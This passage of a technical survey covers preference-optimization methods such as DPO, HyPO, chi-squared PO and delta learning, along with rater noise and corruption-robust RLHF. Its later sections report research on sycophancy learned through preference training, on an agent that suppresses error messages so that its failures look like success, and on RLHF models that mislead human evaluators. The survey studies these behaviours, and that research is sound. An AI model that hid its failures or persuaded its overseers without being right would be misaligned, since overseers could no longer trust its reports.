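Song and colleagues also combined the two approaches in HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, so its effect does not come from new on-policy comparisons.

They first trained two small Pythia language models to summarize text. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the figures are averages over three runs:

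| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reduction in KL divergence is far larger than the variation between runs. The win rates are less certain, particularly for the smaller model, where the standard deviation was about 2.5 points for each method. Standard reinforcement learning with a reward model still had a higher win rate than HyPO.

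A KL divergence of 69 means that the trained model's summaries were typically about 10³⁰ times as likely under that model as under the reference model. Since the summaries had at most 53 tokens, this is an average factor of at least 3.7 per token. Including the reference model in DPO's formula evidently did not keep the policy close to it. When Song and colleagues made five passes through the same comparisons instead of one, HyPO also limited the further drift better than DPO did.

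They then trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, on a public set of comparisons. DPO lowered its average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate against another model's answers rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. The average over five tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. DPO's mixed results are consistent with over-optimization, but the drop on MT-Bench could have other causes.

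### A penalty that matches the uncertainty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimization comes partly from the KL penalty, which is too weak to act as pessimism. If missing information were the only cause, no algorithm could prevent over-optimization. Suppose a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model gives once in a million attempts. The policy is then about 100,000 times as likely as the reference model to give that response, and the data contain almost no information about it. But the KL divergence uses the logarithm of this ratio, so the divergence is only about 1.1.

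A better penalty follows from asking how wrong the reward model can be about a policy's responses. Let e(x,y) be its error, and let C^π be the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{2}\big]}$$

The first factor measures how much the error on data from the reference model can grow when the policy changes. The second is that error, which training makes small. Penalizing C^π therefore lowers a policy's estimated value according to how wrong the estimate may be, as pessimism requires. Apart from constants, C^π is the *chi-squared divergence* between the policy and the reference model. In the example above it is about 10,000.

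*Chi-squared preference optimization* puts this penalty into DPO with a small change to the loss. Wherever DPO has log z, with z = π/π_ref, the new loss has

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and it also clips the difference between the two responses' terms. The z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty that Huang and colleagues keep because without it the best policy could give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which would break the derivation that lets DPO do without a reward model.

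The effect is easiest to see with the three responses again. The reference model gives a and b 49.5% each and c 1%. The true rewards are 0.5 for a and 0 for b and c, but the reward model wrongly scores c at 1. These are the policies that maximize the learned reward minus the penalty:

| Penalty | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.9% |
| KL, β = 0.25 | 77.8% | 10.5% | 11.6% |
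| KL, β = 1 | 61.0% | 37.0% | 2.0% |
| Chi-squared plus KL, β = 0.1 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 5.7% |

With the KL penalty alone, a small β lets the policy exploit the error, and a large β keeps it from learning that a is better than b. No value of β raises the probability of a above 78%. The combined penalty does better because it caps the ratio for any response at roughly 1 + R/β, where rewards range from 0 to R. With β = 0.1 and R = 1, the cap is about 11, while the KL penalty allows ratios of up to e^(R/β), or about 22,000.

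Huang and colleagues prove that their method's loss relative to any policy π\* is at most proportional to √(C^{π\*}/n), where n is the number of comparisons, if β suits that policy. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy. Nobody knows the best β in advance, and a single choice that works for all policies gives a bound proportional to C^{π\*}/√n.

The guarantee also assumes a limit on how far apart the rewards implied by a policy can be. This assumption is essential if nobody has compared c. The new loss, like DPO's, contains only the responses in the data, so minimizing it does not by itself determine the probability of c. But under the new loss, raising c from 1% to 99% implies that its reward is about 103β higher than that of a response whose probability has not changed. Under DPO, the gap is only 4.6β. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a limit on implied rewards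 can rule out the new loss's gap of 10.3, but not DPO's gap of 0.46.

### When the reference model is coverage enough

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their learner fits a reward model in the usual way and adopts the optimal policy for that model under a KL penalty, without pessimism. They prove that the number of comparisons it needs grows only as 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated loss. Methods that maximize reward without a KL penalty generally need a number proportional to 1/ε².

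Part of the explanation is that they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its reward alone, while Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal under their measure satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\;\le\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;e^{1/\beta}$$

Data that cover the reference model also cover all the candidates to some degree, so there is no completely unknown region for a pessimistic algorithm to avoid.

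How much this helps depends on β. The guarantee for the Bradley-Terry model contains the factor (6/β)·e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 for β = 1 but about 80 billion for β = 0.1. A strong penalty keeps the policy so close to the reference model that ordinary estimates suffice. When the penalty is weak, the guarantee is useless in practice, and the first row of the table above shows what can go wrong. Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments with β = 1, on simulated problems with six possible responses where the learner kept collecting new comparisons. Greedy sampling did nearly as well as methods that deliberately explore, but those tests do not show how it performs on a fixed dataset with a weak penalty.

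A strong penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. With β = 1, it can make a response at most 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, so an excellent answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts will remain rare. Pessimism has a similar limit, since it is guaranteed to do nearly as well only as policies that the data cover. With either method, the result depends heavily on how good the responses in the comparisons were.

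## How good the compared responses must be

A demonstrator is optimal when its behaviour is close to the best achievable. For a comparison between two responses, optimality could mean that the chosen response is good in itself, or only that it is better than the rejected one. The difference matters to anyone buying data, because pairs of mediocre responses are cheap, while good responses need strong models or expert writers, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. Two papers published a month apart in 2025 seem to disagree about which kind DPO needs.

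### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the *delta*, even if it could have written a better one than either. They took UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and removed all responses from models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered its average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO, which used the same chosen responses together with the rejected ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

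That gain is small, but a simpler experiment shows the effect more clearly. Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response and trained the 3B model on responses with fixed numbers of headings:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised, 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Supervised, 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
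| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the preference reversed the effect, and pairs with no difference had almost no effect. The result of 81 headings also shows a risk of training on these comparisons, which favored more headings without indicating how many were enough. The model had started to turn nearly every word into a heading.

Another experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses as the chosen ones and those of a smaller 3B Llama model as the rejected ones. The chosen responses were no better than what the 8B model could already write, but training on these pairs still raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the score to 63.2, and supervised training on the 8B model's own responses lowered it to 62.7.

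The largest test started from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models. Its developers had collected responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o had scored those responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had one small model write all the chosen responses and a smaller model from the same family write all the rejected ones. They used no judge to score the responses. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o would have agreed with 80.5% of the labels.

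| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3's own data | several models | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The 3B Qwen model was about as good as the starting model, and pairing its responses with worse ones improved the student as much as the far more expensive data did.

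### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model, logistic regression. A student and two teachers each sort points into two classes, and a vector describes how each of them does it. Accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the vector θ\* of the correct rule. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's labels and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If the teachers' vectors θ_c and θ_r have length 1, the average step moves the student in the direction

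$$\theta_c-\theta_r$$

The better teacher's vector is closer to θ\*, so the difference always points partly towards θ\*, even if both teachers are poor. Errors that the teachers share cancel out. Their other errors remain as noise, which does harm if it reinforces the student's own errors. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the student's and the teachers' vectors make with θ\*. Training can improve the student if

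$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

where each e is the part of the corresponding vector, scaled to length 1, that is perpendicular to θ\*. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular to each other, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs are good enough to improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

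However, the improvement can be tiny. If the errors of all three are unrelated, the geometry limits this student to 80.2% accuracy. With too much training, its accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher. If the two teachers err in the same direction and the weaker one just errs more, the student's accuracy can reach 87%. This may be one reason to take both teachers from the same model family.

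### How large a gap, and how good a response

To find out how much of each kind of quality DPO needs, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

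The chosen responses also had to meet a minimum standard. Those from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, helped less than expected from the size of the gap. But once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. Supervised training helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the student. Even with responses from the 72B model, it helped less than DPO did with chosen responses from the 3B model.

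Two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the student worse. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both are much better than anything the student writes, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

### The case for good chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen responses dominates. Let π_w(y|x) be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and π_l(y|x) that of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

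$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

For any two responses a and b, pairs in which a beats b occur in proportion to π_w(a)π_l(b), and pairs in which b beats a occur in proportion to π_w(b)π_l(a). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a beats b equal the reward of a minus the reward of b. DPO therefore treats log(π_w/π_l) as the reward, whether or not the raters' choices follow that model. Substituting this reward into the known solution of the penalized problem gives the formula.

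If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_l and π_ref cancel and the optimum is π_w, so the trained model's responses are exactly as good as the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues also show that DPO with a small β is close to supervised training when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current model. In their test on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

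Another of their theorems concerns coverage. If a good response never appears in the data, a step of DPO training leaves its probability unchanged.

For their main experiments, Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from best to worst. They then fixed one side of the pair and varied the other. These are the scores on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7:

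| Quality of the response that varies | Worst | Low | Medium | High | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response varies, best one chosen | 36.5 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 33.6 | – |
| Chosen response varies, worst one rejected | – | 25.8 | 26.7 | 30.9 | 36.5 |

Changing the rejected response shifted results by about 3 points, and changing the chosen one shifted them by about 11. But a better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap. In a further test, Pan and colleagues improved the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly constant, which added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. Widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

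### Whether both can be right

The starting model cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups used the same one. The formula doesn't settle it in favour of chosen quality either. Suppose responses are good, middling or poor, and β = 1:

| | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Chosen responses | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Rejected responses | 10% | 30% | 60% |
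| DPO optimum | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| DPO optimum if the rejected responses come from the reference model | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The chosen responses are worse than the reference model's responses, but DPO still improves the model because the rejected responses are even worse. In the last row, training on the same chosen responses makes the model worse. Pan and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses, but their formula implies this limit only in cases like the last row.

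The two groups also studied different ranges of quality. The best responses in Pan and colleagues' data were much better than the student's own, since supervised training on them alone nearly tripled its AlpacaEval score. When such responses are available, copying them produces most of the improvement. Geng and colleagues deliberately studied responses that make a model worse when it copies them.

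Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs still support delta learning to some extent. Training the student to prefer low-quality responses to the worst ones doubled its AlpacaEval score. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, such pairs raised that score from 12.7 to 15.2 but lowered the student's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, from 74.3 to 66.5.

The effect of improving the chosen responses also depends on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares chat answers, seems unusually sensitive to the chosen responses. In Geng and colleagues' experiments with small models, scores on it ranged from 15.8 to 36.1, while the average over all the benchmarks ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. Pan and colleagues gained about one point on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when they improved the chosen responses from low to best.

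Their finding that wider gaps add little is consistent with the plateau at 0.55 if most of their gaps were already large enough to reach it. This cannot be confirmed from the published gaps, because the groups measured quality on different scales.

The real conflict is over responses outside the data. The theorem that their probabilities stay the same assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. A language model uses the same weights for every response, so it can extrapolate, as in the earlier politeness example. In the heading experiment, no response in the DPO data had more than three headings, but the trained model wrote 81. Delta learning depends on this kind of extrapolation.

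### Where weak pairs have worked

The developers of the open Olmo 3 models have since used delta learning on a large scale. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), their 7B reasoning model averaged 70.3 before preference training. Further supervised training on responses from Qwen3-32B lowered the average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, with the same kind of responses paired with ones from Qwen3-0.6B, raised it to 72.9. Qwen3-32B itself scored 83.2, so copying responses from even a much stronger model can make a model worse. *Olmo 3* suggests that this happened because the 7B model had already learned from better data.

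For their chat model, the developers first updated the models that wrote the responses and the judge that scored them. The average score did not improve on that of their older data (55.4 compared with 55.5), probably because the rejected responses were now good too. Including weak models and rejecting the worst response raised the average to 57.4, and adding delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4. The quality of the rejected responses seems to matter when the gap between them and the chosen ones would otherwise be too small.

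Training on the same kind of data can still fail for other reasons. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks. At first, DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs made the model less accurate. The developers traced the problem to a mechanism that balances load between subnetworks, and DPO worked once they switched it off.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested delta learning on mathematical reasoning. Pairs of unchecked answers from two weak models improved an 8B model about as much as pairs of checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using stronger models for the chosen responses, and the same model for the rejected ones, hardly changed the results in mathematics but steadily improved them in science and programming. This raised both the quality of the chosen responses and the quality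 gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the results do not show which of the two helped.

Lee and colleagues report a result that is awkward for delta learning. They paired solutions from a single model so that the chosen and rejected answers covered all four combinations of right and wrong. Every combination raised the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, but some of the gain may not depend on which response was preferred.

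Different weak pairs can also complement each other. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately on pairs from several model families, all weaker than Qwen3-8B, and then merged the resulting weight changes. The merged models gained 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on searching for information, compared with 4.7 and 3.0 for the best single pair of models. Training on all the pairs together did worse than training on pairs from the best single pair of models.

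### What else a gap can teach

A pair of models differs in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider a feature of style, such as bullet points, that appears in a fraction p_c of the chosen model's responses and p_r of the rejected model's. Someone who sees only this feature can guess which response was chosen with accuracy

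$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias, so the student can lower the DPO loss by learning style instead of quality.

In their experiments, the original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, improved a 1B model by 4.8 points on average. Data from single pairs of models lowered its score by 0.1. Qwen3-4B's responses were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's 82% of the time. For one pair of models, a classifier given only the formatting of answers to maths problems separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly.

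Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Three of the four students did better with this data than with the single pairs, but the results remained well below those from the judged data. Covering more writing styles makes a student less likely to learn one model's habits as signs of quality.

These results seem to conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained a 7B model from the same OLMo 2 family on responses from a single pair of Qwen models. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly above the result with its original preference data. The two papers differed in the models they trained and in most of the models that wrote the responses, and it is unclear which difference matters.

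Undesirable behaviour can pass to the student in the same way. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Olmo 3's 7B chat model did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the delta-learning pairs, did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones.

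Training on only those pairs produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. This log ratio is the same kind of quantity as the reward log(π_w/π_l) in Pan and colleagues' formula.

Blank and colleagues found no example of the behaviour in the training data, so removing bad examples would not have prevented it. Supervised training on the chosen responses and DPO on judged pairs from many models each caused less than half of the increase. The larger Qwen model was better overall but worse in this respect, and DPO taught the student both differences.

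## Human errors that coverage does not correct

Human raters also pass on their mistakes through their comparisons. More data can average out random mistakes, but if raters share a bias, the model just learns that bias more accurately.

### Random slips and shared biases

Suppose a rater presses the wrong button 20% of the time, whatever the two responses are. If a careful rater would choose response A with probability p, then A wins in the data with probability

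$$0.8\,p+0.2\,(1-p)=0.2+0.6\,p$$

When slips change the rate at which people choose a response from p to 0.2 + 0.6p, the better response in every pair still wins more often, because the new rate rises with p and equals one half when p does. However, the slips make each label less informative, so telling two nearly equal responses apart takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1/0.6²). A learner that knows the error rate can recover p by subtracting 0.2 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.6.

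A learner that doesn't account for the slips will underestimate large differences. No response wins more than 80% of these comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model never infers a reward gap above 1.4. Suppose a style of answer is better by 1 on three prompts out of four but worse by 10 on the fourth, where it leads to dangerous advice. Its true average effect is −1.75, but from the noisy labels the model infers gaps of 0.57 and −1.39, which average +0.08 across the four prompts. A learner that has to use one style for every prompt will therefore choose the dangerous one.

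A bias that all raters share is worse, because more comparisons make the wrong answer more likely to win the majority. Suppose all raters unconsciously give longer answers a bonus of 1.5, and a short answer is truly better than a long one by 1. The long answer then wins 62% of the time. The short answer has a 22% chance of winning the majority of nine comparisons, and practically no chance of winning the majority of a thousand. Adding comparisons across more subjects and lengths only lets the learner measure the bonus more precisely.

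Comparing only equally long answers would hide the bias, but people sometimes do want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) with two corrections, one that balanced lengths in the data and one that separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where raters favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between length and reward in recent models, even though their training was meant to remove length bias. Part of that correlation may be legitimate, if longer answers are often better.

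Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using a reward model learned from people's choices, can turn a slight bias in those choices into a large change in behaviour. Suppose 30% of a model's responses flatter the user, and raters prefer a flattering response to an equally good plain one 52.5% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e, which raises its share from 30% to 54%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how comparisons lead to this change in behaviour. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which builds on that analysis, agreement with the user becomes more or less common depending on its covariance with the learned reward. It becomes more common if the starting model's agreeable responses have a higher learned reward, on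 average, than its other responses. The paper adds that labels can also shift with the rater's own state.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Someone has to recognise a bias before they can correct it. A rater who picks long answers may value detail or mistake length for care. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot show whether a choice like this reflects a preference or a bias.

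They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour and so includes all the person's biases. The learner knows the person's behaviour perfectly and tries to work out both parts. If any planner is possible, every reward function fits. For example, take an operator who always grips cups by the rim:

- The operator may want to grip the rim and be good at getting what they want.
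- The operator may want to avoid the rim and be consistently wrong about how to do so.
- The operator may want nothing at all and act from habit.

Recordings in new kitchens would not help, because all three explanations can predict the same behaviour there too. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that, whatever policy a learner adopts without knowing the reward function, its suboptimality under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

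Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, assuming a programming language in which basic operations are short. The second explanation then differs from the first only by two minus signs, one in the reward and one in the planner. The third is hardly longer than a program for the behaviour itself. In contrast, the explanation that most people would find reasonable has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

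This last step is a conjecture, and there are good reasons to doubt it. If goals and biases actually produced the behaviour, the reasonable explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate it. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could in the same way split the history of the universe into initial conditions and a "law" that only lists every event, but few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

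These objections do not solve the problem that adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. In physics, such a near-tie is harmless because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, if two theories make identical predictions, either will do in practice. But a robot that serves the rim-gripping operator must act on one explanation, and the first two require opposite grips.

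Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. Observation cannot supply them. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The methods in earlier sections also rely on them. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that errors are random, and a declared suboptimality bound requires someone to know how far a teacher is from optimal. Wider coverage can make the conclusions more precise but cannot show whether the assumptions are right.

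### What raters cannot see

Some errors arise because the rater sees only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a rater sees an observation o(s) of an attempt s and forms a belief B about what might lie behind it. The rater then judges the attempt by its expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

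Given unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs, which measures how good the attempt looks, rather than the true return G. Lang and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO.

In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater reads only the log. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden one −6 because the user won't know to fix it, and no attempt 0. A rater who sees an empty log may think a hidden failure and no attempt equally likely, and so value the log at −3. Since this is higher than −5, training teaches the agent to hide its failures. Training would stop rewarding this only if the rater thought a hidden failure at least five times as likely as no attempt. Even a million recorded hidden failures would not correct the error, because the rater would see an empty log each time.

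Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite fault is *overjustification*, where the agent does worse at the task in order to look good, for instance by writing long, unwanted logs because the rater distrusts silence. Lang and colleagues prove that if each attempt always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best but is not optimal must show at least one of these faults when compared with an optimal policy that does not also look best.

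Modelling the rater's belief helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues tried it in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF failed. It found the optimal behaviour in three, though in one of these only by luck. In the fourth, the comparisons could not determine the reward even when the belief was known exactly. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so only a weighted average of the two outcomes' values can be inferred from the rater's choices. A reward function that strongly favours suppression can therefore fit every choice the rater could make.

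Raters with full access can still make errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that raters may be unable to identify the relevant features of what they see or quantify how much they value those features, so it models what raters believe about them. *RLHS* (2025) extends the argument to raters who cannot predict consequences, as when someone rates advice before acting on it, and proposes collecting feedback in hindsight, using simulated outcomes.

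### Models that convince without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions.

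RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the evaluators' judgements:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

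The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people cannot explain the increase. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests that an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

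The reading results have a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passage, so both could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The code also cut the passages given to the model in training so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

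The original reading figures are therefore probably weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. But the two experiments together support Lang and colleagues' argument, since training improved accuracy once the reward model had access to the evidence. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but the reward for programming resembled the evaluators' own method of writing two or three simple tests.

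### How coverage changes the harm from wrong labels

Coverage cannot remove a shared bias, but it affects how much harm a limited number of wrong labels can do. In the earlier example, medical questions made up 1% of the comparisons and 20% of use. If 1% of the labels are wrong, they do little harm when spread evenly, but when they are all on medical questions, the model is trained on bad labels for the kind of prompt that makes up a fifth of its use. In general, if errors spoil a share ε of the data, a policy with concentrability coefficient C can encounter them up to Cε of the time.

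Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse the worst case, in which an adversary may rewrite any share ε of the comparisons. Their method repeatedly fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit worst, and fits again. It then chooses a policy pessimistically. These are their bounds on the loss when data are plentiful, leaving out all other factors:

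| What the compared attempts cover | Loss grows as | With 1% corrupted | Cut in corruption that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions of feature space | about ε | 0.01 | 2 times |
| Directions that matter for the target policy, plus a second coverage condition | √ε | 0.1 | 4 times |
| Directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 16 times |

More data with the same share of corruption does not bring these bounds to zero. But they are upper bounds, and the last row partly reflects a limitation of the algorithm, so the true difference between the rows may be smaller.

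Randomly flipped labels are easier to deal with. *SquareχPO* (2025) modifies the chi-squared method described earlier so that, even with such flips, its loss shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. It needs coverage of only one good policy. An earlier robust version of DPO needed coverage of all policies, and its guarantee improved only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons.

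Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R³M, caps the extra weight that ordinary training gives to labels the model finds unlikely, so a single absurd label cannot do much damage. They prove that the average squared error in reward differences is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\text{wrong labels}+\text{state-action pairs}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

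A hundred wrong labels stop mattering as the dataset grows, but errors still matter if 10% of the labels are always wrong. The bound also covers only the kinds of pairs that people compared, and *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) points out that the bound gives no guarantee for the final policy.

In simulations, performance depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Bukharin and colleagues first made errors most likely on close comparisons. At the highest noise level, ordinary training still reached 79% of the return achievable with the true reward for a half-cheetah and 53% for a four-legged "ant". When they flipped the labels on the quarter of comparisons with the largest true differences, ordinary training reached only 9% and 21%. R³M raised these figures only to 21% and 26%.

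On real human comparisons, R³M flagged 1.2% of labels as outliers in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarization dataset. Adding it to DPO raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. These percentages of flagged labels leave out biases that most raters share, because a shared bias does not produce outliers. If most raters favour long answers, the reward model will learn to favour them too, and the labels that look wrong will come from the few raters who judged correctly.

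### Experts, crowds and differing values

If raters err independently, several less accurate raters can replace one expert. The majority verdict of nine raters who are each right 70% of the time is as accurate as the verdict of one expert who is right 90% of the time. For a single verdict, the expert is cheaper if they charge less than nine times as much as one rater.

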